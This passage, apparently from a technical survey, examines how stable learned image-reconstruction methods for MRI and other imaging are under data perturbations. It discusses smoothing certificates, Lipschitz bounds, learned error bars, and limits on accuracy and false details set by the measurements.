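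Kumar and Goldstein included a small reconstruction problem in their tests. The network recovered handwritten digits and tiny colour photographs from 256 random weighted sums of the pixels, and the attacker could perturb those sums. For 50 test images at each setting, they certified a limit on the total variation of the change in the image, a measure that ignores uniform changes in brightness. In all their experiments, the smoothed output differed from the ordinary output by much less than the certified limit.

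The method becomes much less practical as the number of measurements grows, because the budget limits the norm of the whole perturbation, while σ is the noise in each value. With a million samples and Kumar and Goldstein's settings, the method cannot certify budgets above about 2.8σ, because R would have to cover more of the distribution than the samples can confirm. In the MRI simulation with 21,882 real values, the smoothing noise has a norm of about 148σ, so certifying a 1% perturbation would require noise with more than half the norm of the measurements. A million reconstructions would also take about 28 hours per scan at a tenth of a second each.

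The guarantee applies to the smoothed method, not to the original network, whose output may still change sharply under a small perturbation. It also limits only how much the output changes. Smoothing can make a reconstruction stable by blurring away detail that a doctor needs, and the guarantee does not measure that loss.

### Smoothing inside an unrolled network

In *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)* (2023), Liang, Nguyen and colleagues smoothed only the learned part of an MRI network and found that smoothing the whole network was ineffective. Their main example is MoDL, which alternates between a denoising network and a least-squares step that makes the image fit the measured data more closely. In each round, SMUG adds noise separately to several copies of the current image, denoises each copy, and passes their average to the least-squares step.

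Averaging makes the denoiser stable if its output has a limited norm. If no output exceeds a norm of B, the average has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2B/(√(2π)σ), because a small shift of the input barely changes the distribution of the noisy copies. Let dₙ be the change in the image after n rounds that a measurement perturbation δ causes. The theorem follows from

dₙ₊₁ ≤ α‖A‖‖δ‖ + r dₙ,  with r = 2Bα/(√(2π)σ) and d₀ ≤ ‖A‖‖δ‖.

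Here α is the norm of (AᴴA + I)⁻¹, and Aᴴ is the conjugate transpose of A. The first term comes from the perturbed data and the second from the previous round. If r is below 1, the total change stays below a fixed multiple of ‖δ‖ however many rounds the network runs. With very strong noise, that multiple approaches α‖A‖, which is at most 1 if A is suitably scaled.

The condition on r is hard to meet. In undersampled single-coil MRI, α and ‖A‖ are both 1, so σ must exceed about 0.8B. On a 320 × 320 image, noise of that strength has a norm about 255 times B, the largest norm the denoiser's output can have. No denoiser could recover anything useful from such an input. Liang and colleagues state σ = 0.01 for the version that smooths the whole network. With that value, r is about 80 even if B is only 1, and the bound after eight rounds is roughly 10¹⁵ times the perturbation.

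The evidence for SMUG at practical noise levels is therefore experimental. Liang and colleagues attacked it on fastMRI brain and knee scans with ten gradient steps in k-space. On knee scans with fourfold undersampling, a variant that averages with learned weights beat both adversarial training and a diffusion method by more than 1 decibel at one attack strength. SMUG was trained with eight rounds and stayed stable when they ran it for up to 16. But ten steps is a short search against a randomized method, and SMUG failed against the later attacks by Saberi and colleagues.

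### Methods that are stable by construction

A designer can also choose a method whose Lipschitz constant is known in advance. The classical example is Tikhonov regularization, which minimizes ½‖Au − y‖² + λ‖u‖² over images u. del Aguila Pla, Neumayer and Unser (2022), in *Stability of Image-Reconstruction Algorithms*, give its Lipschitz constant as the largest value of

√σₘ / (σₘ + 2λ),

where the σₘ are the eigenvalues of AAᵀ. Increasing λ makes the method more stable but also more biased.

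The two-pixel example from the first section shows the drawback. In that example, A keeps the first pixel and multiplies the second by 0.01, so the eigenvalues of AᵀA are 1 and 0.0001.

| 2λ | Lipschitz constant | Share of the second pixel recovered from clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 9.1 | 9.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.0% |

The reconstruction in the last row is extremely stable but has almost lost the second pixel. Any method, learned or not, faces some version of this trade-off wherever A shrinks changes in the image.

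Other penalties give weaker guarantees. For a penalty that sums the p-th powers of the image's coefficients, del Aguila Pla and colleagues prove that the reconstruction is locally Lipschitz when 1 < p ≤ 2, with a constant that depends on the range of measurements. For p > 2, they prove only that the change in the reconstruction is at most proportional to ‖δ‖ to the power 1/(p − 1). When p = 3, this power is a square root, so making the perturbation a hundred times smaller may make the change only ten times smaller. The sparsity methods closest to TV minimization use p = 1, and their stability depends on extra conditions on A.

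A learned penalty can have the same kind of guarantee as Tikhonov regularization. Suppose that the method minimizes ½‖Au − y‖² + R(u), and that R curves upwards at least as strongly as (μ/2)‖u‖² in every direction. If a perturbation δ changes the reconstruction by d, the conditions for a minimum imply

‖Ad‖² + μ‖d‖² ≤ ‖Ad‖ ‖δ‖ ≤ ‖Ad‖² + ‖δ‖²/4,

and therefore ‖d‖ ≤ ‖δ‖/(2√μ). This holds for every linear forward operator, and it doesn't matter whether a person designed R or a network learned it. The argument uses only the gradient of R, so a network may also supply that gradient directly, as long as it is strongly monotone: a change d in the image has to change the gradient by a vector whose inner product with d is at least μ‖d‖².

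Plain convexity (μ = 0) is not enough, because the two-pixel problem with R = 0 is convex and its solution still magnifies errors a hundredfold.

Learned penalties don't have these properties automatically, but Auras and colleagues describe several ways to impose them. Some groups build the penalty from a network that is convex in its input. Others add a term to the training objective that discourages a large Lipschitz constant, which helps but gives no proven bound for the trained network. When a denoiser replaces the penalty, the usual convergence proofs require that it never enlarge the difference between two images, a condition ordinary denoising networks do not meet.

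Brau and colleagues describe how to build networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Each layer is constrained to have a constant of at most 1, for example by keeping the largest singular value of its weight matrix at or below 1, and this guarantees the same bound for the whole network. The designer therefore fixes the product of the layer norms before training, instead of computing a loose bound from it afterwards. Certifying a classifier's prediction then takes a single run of the network. They report that such networks have become steadily more accurate over ten years, but their tutorial concentrates on classification.

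For an unrolled network, the difference can be large. In the update from the first section, each round adds a learned correction to the current image. The data-agreement step does not shrink changes in kernel directions, so a correction with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can double such a change in each round. With ‖A‖ = 1, a step size of 1 and eight rounds, the guaranteed limit is 511‖δ‖. If each round instead applies a denoiser with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 after the data-agreement step, the change can grow by at most ‖δ‖ per round, and the limit after eight rounds is 9‖δ‖.

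That denoiser's stability also prevents it from turning a faint difference between two images into a strong one. It can therefore restore the contrast of a barely visible structure only gradually, with help from the data, if at all.

### A bound on the average worst case

van Maarschalkerwaart and colleagues carry the basic certificate over from one image to a distribution. Let R be the mean squared error on the original data, and let ε now limit the average squared change that an adversary may make to the measurements. They prove that the mean squared error under the worst such change is at most

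(√R + L√ε)².

This has the same form as the certificate at the start of this section, but uses root-mean-square values instead of the values for one image. With R = 4, L = 3 and ε = 1, the worst-case mean squared error is at most 25.

In a more general version, the adversary may change the true images as well as the measurements, and √(1 + L²) replaces L. This raises the bound in the example to 26.6. The change matters most when L is small and very little when L is large. In a test problem where L was close to 1, L was 27.6% lower than √(1 + L²).

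The formula is a useful training objective because it directly penalizes a large L, in proportion to the expected disturbance. For a linear method, van Maarschalkerwaart and colleagues found that training removed the directions beyond the intrinsic dimension of the data, similar to how classical methods discard the directions that A shrinks most.

Using the formula to certify a trained network still requires a proved upper bound on L, and using the product of layer norms as that bound may make the result useless. R also describes the data at hand, so if those are 500 scans, the theorem alone doesn't give the error on scan 501. The general version allows for different images, but another patient's image is usually far from any in the data, so covering it may require a very large ε.

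### Estimating sensitivity from samples

Proved bounds are so hard to compute that several groups have estimated sensitivity instead. Bhutto, Zhu and colleagues did this for AUTOMAP, a fully learned MRI network, in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Learning-Based Image Reconstruction* (2023). They reconstructed each scan with and without added Gaussian noise, then divided the change in the output by the change in the input.

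They call the result a local Lipschitz value and describe it as an upper bound. However, the inequality they write down goes the other way:

L ≥ ‖f(y + e) − f(y)‖ / ‖e‖.

L is the largest such ratio over all pairs of inputs, so a sampled ratio can underestimate L but never exceed it. Using a sampled ratio in place of L in the basic certificate would therefore give no guarantee. In the three-unit network, random noise of size 1 around zero typically gives a ratio of about 0.1, the worst perturbation within the budget gives 5.01, and the global constant is 50.0.

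The local Lipschitz value may still help to flag poor reconstructions. On 5,000 brain scans, Bhutto and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.85 between this value and the mean absolute error (a correlation of 1 would mean both put the scans in the same order). The correlation was 0.71 for a U-Net that removes noise from MRI scans and 0.77 for a CT U-Net. They suggest that a hospital set a threshold and use another method to reconstruct scans above it.

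The correlation dropped to 0.44 on 5,000 knee scans, which were unlike anything in AUTOMAP's training data. Some of these scans, in particular bright images that filled the whole frame, had low sensitivity but a large error. A threshold on sensitivity would have missed these errors, although warnings are most needed on unfamiliar scans.

Bhutto and colleagues also tried to tell the knee scans from the brain scans automatically. When one scan of each kind was compared, the knee scan had the higher local Lipschitz value 88% of the time and the higher variance between four noisy reconstructions 99.94% of the time. The paper's summary wrongly attributes the 99.94% figure to a metric based on the local Lipschitz value.

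### Learned error bars

Another approach trains a network to predict where a reconstruction may be wrong. In *Interval Neural Networks as Instability Detectors for Image Reconstructions*, Macdonald, März and colleagues (2020) replaced the weights in the last layers of a trained network with intervals. The network then outputs a lower and an upper value for each pixel. Training penalizes wide ranges and true values that fall outside them.

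The arithmetic resembles bound propagation, in which the interval contains every output that a perturbation within the budget can cause. Here the interval shows where the true pixel value usually lay in the training data. It is not a proved bound, because an attack could push the output outside it.

Macdonald and colleagues made attacks that damaged a random 50 × 50 patch and compared how much each pixel of the reconstruction changed with how much the width of its interval changed. The table gives the correlations, along with those for two other methods. One predicts a variance for each pixel, and the other measures how much the output varies when random parts of the network are switched off.

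| Method | Denoising | Limited-angle CT |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Predicted variance | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Random switching-off | 0.20 | 0.28 |

These figures somewhat overstate how well this would work in practice. They come from comparing the interval widths before and after the attack, whereas a hospital would have only the attacked scan. The attacks also perturbed the network's crude input image instead of the measurements.

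Giannakopoulos, Gautham Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, added a statistical guarantee. Two U-Nets predict a lower and an upper limit for each pixel from a finished VarNet reconstruction. Conformal calibration then scales all the intervals by one factor, chosen on scans not used in training, so that on average no more than a set share of pixels falls outside them. For brain scans with fourfold undersampling, calibration widened the intervals by 54%.

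This guarantee partly answers the question about new patients that the Lipschitz certificate leaves open. It covers new scans without requiring their true images, provided the scans come from the same population as the calibration scans. However, it covers ordinary errors and not the worst perturbation within a budget, because an attack changes the data so that they no longer resemble the calibration scans.

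Averaging over pixels is another weakness. A false lesion of 40 pixels occupies 0.04% of a 320 × 320 image, so all 40 could lie outside their intervals without noticeably changing the overall share of pixels that lie inside theirs.

On brain scans with fourfold undersampling, Giannakopoulos and colleagues report a correlation between interval width and actual error of 0.91 after blurring both maps and 0.39 without blurring. They attribute the lower figure to noise in single pixels. The interval maps are therefore better at marking a suspicious region than a suspicious pixel. In one test, the intervals widened around an artificial bright lesion of a kind absent from the training data.

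The two U-Nets receive only the reconstruction, not the measurements. If VarNet produces a false but realistic structure, they can flag it only by its appearance, and Giannakopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals become unreliable when the reconstruction is confidently wrong. They did not test any attacks. Macdonald and colleagues did, but designed them without regard to the intervals. A stronger test would search for a perturbation that adds a false detail and keeps the interval around it narrow.

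## Limits that the measurements set for every method

An upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is useful only if it is small, and some pairs of images make a small constant impossible for any accurate method. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that two images x and x′ have measurements within η of each other, and that a method f recovers both from clean data to within δ. If L is the Lipschitz constant of f, the triangle inequality gives

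‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − f(Ax)‖ + ‖f(Ax) − f(Ax′)‖ + ‖f(Ax′) − x′‖ ≤ δ + Lη + δ,

and therefore

L ≥ (‖x − x′‖ − 2δ)/η.

For images at distance 1, with δ = 0.05 and η = 0.01, L must be at least 90. The proof assumes nothing about how f works, so it applies to TV minimization as well as networks.

An attacker who has such a pair also doesn't need to search for a perturbation. Adding e = Ax′ − Ax, which has a norm of at most 0.01, to the measurements of x gives the measurements of x′. The method then returns an image within 0.05 of x′, so its error on x is at least 0.95.

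The inequality also means that a bound on L limits accuracy. In the same example, a network certified to have L at most 5 must have an error of at least (1 − 5 × 0.01)/2 = 0.475 on one of the two images. If the two images have identical measurements, the error on one of them is at least 0.5 whatever L is.

### Theorems on accuracy, stability and false details

Gottschling and colleagues prove this inequality for continuous methods, using one number for both δ and η. They add that the bound holds at every point in some small ball around Ax, so the instability affects more than a single data vector. Their theorem also covers a method that recovers x well but returns a wrong image x″ for x′. The bound then uses x″ in place of x′, and the method is unstable even if x and x′ are nearly identical.

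They illustrated the trade-off with three copies of the unrolled network from Genzel and colleagues, trained on ellipse images with no noise, low noise or high noise. The copy trained without noise was the most accurate on clean data and the least stable under attack, while the high-noise copy was the least accurate and the most stable. When the researchers added a line of text to a test image, only the high-noise copy failed to reconstruct the text. The low-noise copy gained some stability and still reconstructed it, so not every gain in stability requires a large loss of accuracy.

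A method can also be stable and still produce false details. Let h be a detail, such as a small lesion, with ‖Ah‖ ≤ δ. Gottschling and colleagues prove that if a stable f recovers even one image x + h to within δ, then it also reconstructs the lesion-free image x as x + h, to within (1 + 2L)δ, for every perturbation of size at most δ. This holds because the perturbed data from x differ from the data for x + h by at most 2δ, so the two outputs differ by at most 2Lδ. With L = 5 and δ = 0.01, a lesion of norm 1 appears in the image of a patient who does not have it, with an error of at most 0.11.

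In one experiment, they trained a U-Net on 1,200 brain scans and one more scan to which they had added two drawings, a thumb and a Mickey Mouse. The Mickey Mouse consisted entirely of frequencies that the mask skipped, so it left no trace in the measurements. They then gave the network measurements of the same brain with only the thumb. These were identical to the measurements of the training scan, so a network that had learned to reproduce that scan had to insert the Mickey Mouse, and it did. It also inserted the Mickey Mouse, but not the thumb, into the brain without either drawing. The measurements did not force this second error, because the thumb leaves a clear trace in them and its absence distinguished them from those of the training scan. The experiment shows that such errors can occur with a detail designed for the purpose, but not how often they occur with real lesions.

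Another theorem concerns whole classes of images. If a method has a Lipschitz constant L and an error of at most δ on a finite set of images, and a detail h satisfies ‖Ah‖ ≤ δ/(4L), then there are infinitely many larger classes containing that set on which the method gets the detail wrong for nearly every new image. If the original set has a probability of 1% in such a class, the failure rate is at least 99%. The original set may include the test images, so good test results don't rule out this failure.

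The proof builds these classes to suit the method by taking one training image and adding many versions of the almost invisible detail. The method returns roughly the original image for all of them. Brain scans need not form such a class for the theorem to hold. The theorem also shows that an algorithm given the class avoids the errors. That algorithm finds the image in the class that matches the data exactly and returns a network that outputs it, but this approach would fail with even slight noise.

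Gottschling and colleagues also prove that Gaussian noise can cause the damage with a probability as close to 1 as desired, if the noise has a suitable mean of norm at most η. That mean can be the damaging perturbation itself, so the result doesn't show that ordinary zero-mean noise is likely to cause harm.

Their last theorem shows that a network with a small training error can have a larger worst-case error than the best possible method. If two images at distance 1 have the same data, the reconstruction with the smallest worst-case error is the image halfway between them, which has an error of 0.5 on each. A network that saw only one of them in training will learn to return that one and have an error of 1 on the other.

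Even when the measurements are good enough, an accurate, stable network can exist that no algorithm can find. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, constructed well-conditioned problems where this happens. For any whole number K above 2, there are cases in which no training algorithm, even a randomized one, can compute a network correct to K digits with a probability above one half. An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but only with arbitrarily many training data, and K − 2 digits with a limited number. They also give conditions under which the difficulty disappears, and built stable networks under those conditions by unrolling an optimization method. The existence of a good network therefore does not guarantee that training can find it, but the theorem does not show that MRI or CT is among the impossible cases.

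### Kernel size

The inequality compares noise-free data. If the data for each image can contain noise of size up to η, two images x and x′ can produce the same data vector when ‖A(x − x′)‖ is at most 2η. The worst-case kernel size is the largest distance between two realistic images that can share a data vector in this way.

For every method, the largest worst-case error W over the class of realistic images is at least half the kernel size. When two of these images share the same data, the method returns a single image for both, and its distance from at least one of them is at least half the distance between the two. This lower bound does not apply to each image separately, since a method that always returned x would have no error on x.

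Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues (2026), in *Average Kernel Sizes*, turn this into an average that a computer can calculate. For each of a number of data vectors, their algorithm collects several images that could have produced that vector with some allowed noise. These images are a sample of the vector's feasible set. The average kernel size S is the average distance between two images in the same sample, or the root-mean-square distance if the study measures root-mean-square error.

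A method's average error is again at least S/2. If a method has errors a and b on two images with the same data, the distance between the images is at most a + b. Averaging over all pairs gives S ≤ 2 × (average error). This bound holds exactly for the collected images and requires no assumptions about sampling, but it holds only if the data set includes all the alternatives.

The algorithm's main difficulty is finding the alternatives. One test used fluorescence microscopy, where the task is to locate a glowing molecule from noisy pixel counts. The researchers drew 1,501 possible solutions for each of 25 measurements. The table gives root-mean-square errors in nanometres for imaging conditions that worsen from A1 to A4.

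| Condition | Floor (S/2) | Mean of the possible positions | Most probable position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.86 | 2.63 | 3.61 |
| A2 | 2.81 | 3.97 | 5.09 |
| A3 | 4.45 | 6.30 | 9.32 |
| A4 | 8.23 | 11.64 | 16.92 |

The mean's error is always about 1.41 times the floor. The mean of N alternatives has the lowest possible root-mean-square error, S√((N − 1)/(2N)), which equals S/2 for two alternatives and approaches 0.71S for many. The floor is therefore about 29% below the lowest error any method could reach.

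When the forward operator is linear, there is a simpler way to compute a lower bound on every method's error. Every image is the sum of a part that the measurements determine and a part v in the operator's kernel. Reversing the sign of v gives a second image with the same measurements at a distance of 2‖v‖ from the first, so any method has an error of at least ‖v‖ on one of the two. For satellite images enlarged fourfold, this gave a lower bound of 144.9. Bicubic interpolation had an error of 161.4 on the data set with these second images added, so by this measure no method could improve on it much. A diffusion model had an error of 184.1.

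The shortcut is valid only if the reversed images are realistic. Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues checked this by eye for satellite images, but the assumption looks doubtful for single-coil MRI. In that setting, ‖v‖ is exactly the error of the zero-filled image on noiseless data. Trained networks routinely achieve lower error than zero-filling on real scans, so a lower bound of ‖v‖ must come from reversed images that no patient would produce.

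### When a method adds or loses a detail

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* uses the feasible set to determine when a false detail can occur. The theory applies to methods whose outputs are realistic and fit the data to within the noise level. Suppose that the true image is x and the data are Ax + e. These are also the data of x + h with the noise e − Ah, because

Ax + e = A(x + h) + (e − Ah).

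A false detail in one patient's image would thus be a correct finding in another patient with the same data. For a given set of noise vectors e and a tolerance of at most half of ‖h‖, such a method adds h to x if and only if

- it recovers x + h to within the tolerance for all the matching noise vectors e − Ah;
- it returns x + h exactly for at least one of them that is within the noise level.

Both conditions concern accuracy on x + h, the image the method returned, so a researcher can test them by simulating new measurements of the reconstruction, without knowing the true image. The researcher still has to check whether a realistic image without the detail also fits the data.

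The same reasoning limits a false detail h. Its measurements Ah have a norm of at most twice the noise level, and its size is at most the diameter of the feasible set, which is the largest distance between two images in the set. If a detail leaves a clear trace in the data, adding or removing it makes the output stop fitting the data. Nobody has the complete set of realistic images, so a diameter computed from samples is too small to be a safe upper limit.

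Stability does not help against these errors. Let D be the diameter of the feasible set, and suppose that a method's output stays less than D/2 from one realistic image z under all allowed noise. Some image in the feasible set is at least about D/2 from z. If that image is the true one, the method still returns an image close to z, with a false detail. The paper concludes that jittering does not protect against false details of this kind. The result also applies to methods that fit the data and return nearly the same image every time, even if they are less stable.

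A method can avoid this problem by returning widely differing images for the same data, which at least warns the user, or by returning an unrealistic compromise such as a blur. The compromise has the smaller worst-case error. Consistent with this, Denker and colleagues observed that in uncertain regions, learned regularizers blurred the image and generative methods filled in false structures. *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (2023) proves a related limit for deterministic methods. When the measurements lose information, a method's Lipschitz constant must grow as its outputs look more natural and fit the data better.

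A test with handwritten digits shows how noise raises the limits. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* describes three networks trained to enlarge digits from 12 × 12 pixels, one without noise and the others at noise levels of 0.3 and 0.6. Without noise, no two training digits had the same small image, so the kernel size was zero, and the network made no false digits in 100 test images. The closest small images were only 0.2 to 0.4 apart, however, and false digits appeared at a noise level of 0.3 and became more frequent at 0.6.

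### Brain scans and satellite images

For MRI, the same paper reports a search for natural pairs in more than 16,500 fastMRI brain slices, with simulated single-coil measurements at eightfold undersampling, that found none. Even for the closest pairs of measurements, a U-Net reconstructed details of each slice that the other lacked, so the difference between the measurements carried information about anatomy, not just noise.

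They then made pairs by hand. They cut a detail out of one scan, kept only the part of it in the kernel, and blended this into another scan. If the result still looks realistic, the measurements are not enough to determine whether the detail is there. They added and removed blood vessels this way, replaced a ventricle (a fluid-filled cavity in the brain) and added a pineal cyst. All these images looked realistic, and the U-Net reconstructed them without the change. They also tried a larger mass, but much of it was visible in the measurements, so the part in the kernel no longer resembled the original. A method that fits the data therefore could not have produced that mass in error.

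Automatically replacing the ventricle gave 2,000 pairs, of which 1,686 remained after filtering. The larger of the U-Net's two errors on each pair was rarely as low as the floor, but it was of the same order of magnitude. However, the filter had removed reconstructions that did not fit the data, which are the cases where the network was most clearly at fault.

The satellite experiments used a diffusion model that sharpens images from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5 metres. The condition of certain buildings barely affected the coarse image, so no method could determine it from that image alone. Removing a group of houses did leave a trace, and the altered image showed a blur where the houses had been. The 179 image pairs were too few to search for whole images with matching data, so the researchers cut the images into about 100,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which are small enough for different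 patches to share nearly the same coarse version.

### Reading an attack result against the floor

The kernel size helps to determine whether a large error under attack comes from the measurements or the method. Suppose that the feasible set for the perturbed data has a diameter of 1. An error of 0.6 is then mostly due to the measurements, since no method can get below 0.5 on every image in the set. When the error is between 0.5 and 1, the method may have returned the wrong one of two plausible images. An error of 5 is due to the method. A realistic output that fits the data would be at most 1 away from the true image, so this output must be unrealistic or disagree with the data.

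When the diameter is estimated from samples, only an error far above the estimate is good evidence against the method, and even then the samples may have missed an important alternative. In the ventricle experiment, some errors exceeded the estimated diameter because the samples had missed such an alternative.

Some errors described in earlier sections can easily be traced to either the networks or the measurements. A classical method still produced good images from Antun and colleagues' perturbed data, which suggests that the networks caused the errors. The vulnerability to Alaifari and colleagues' spikes seems to come from the measurements, since it affects every method that recovers an image both with and without a spike.

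Changing the scan can change the limit set by the measurements, but training cannot. Genzel and colleagues' switch from radial to vertical lines in k-space may be an example. It made both TV minimization and a network more fragile, even though it used more measurements. A fault in the network alone would not explain the change in TV minimization.

The geometry of the mask may explain this. A pattern of vertical stripes whose brightness varies in any way from top to bottom has all its frequencies in two columns of k-space, one for the stripe frequency and one for its negative. A mask made of vertical lines keeps or skips each column as a whole, so if it skips these two, the entire pattern is in the kernel. Radial lines cross the same columns at many points, so they record something of almost every such pattern. The number of measurements is therefore a poor predictor of the floor without their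 locations in k-space.

### Whether real images form such pairs

All these limits depend on pairs of realistic images that differ greatly but have nearly the same measurements. There may be no such pairs among real images, in which case a network could be both accurate and stable.

For some classes of images this is provable. Gottschling and colleagues consider images with few large wavelet coefficients, and forward operators with the robust null space property. Roughly, this property keeps every such image well away from the kernel. ℓ1-minimization then has an error of at most a constant times the noise, and two such images with measurements within η of each other are at most a constant times η apart, so the inequality no longer requires a large Lipschitz constant. They conclude that under these conditions sparsity methods are unlikely to produce the false details in their theorems. But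 the absence of bad pairs depends only on the images and the forward operator, so a network that reconstructs the same images from the same data would benefit from it too, although the network could still be unstable for other reasons.

The theorems do not contradict the reply, because they are conditional. If a bad pair exists, every method must fail on it in some way, but whether one exists depends on the anatomy and the scanner. The failed search through 16,500 brain slices is weak evidence that none exist, because two patients' brains differ almost everywhere and a data set would hardly ever contain the same brain with and without a cyst. The pasted details are better evidence that such pairs are possible at eightfold undersampling, at least for small structures. That evidence depends on a judgement by eye that the altered scans are realistic, and a less severe mask would leave fewer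 such pairs.

A proof that a network is robust would also limit how far apart the two images in a bad pair can be. Suppose that a network has an error of at most δ on the clean data of every realistic image, and is proved to have an error of at most w under any perturbation of size up to η. Then no two realistic images with measurements within η of each other can be more than w + δ apart, because changing one image's measurements into the other's would otherwise cause an error above w. The robust networks of Genzel and colleagues suggest that their ellipse images contain few bad pairs, but attacks give only a lower bound on the worst-case error, and this argument needs an upper bound.
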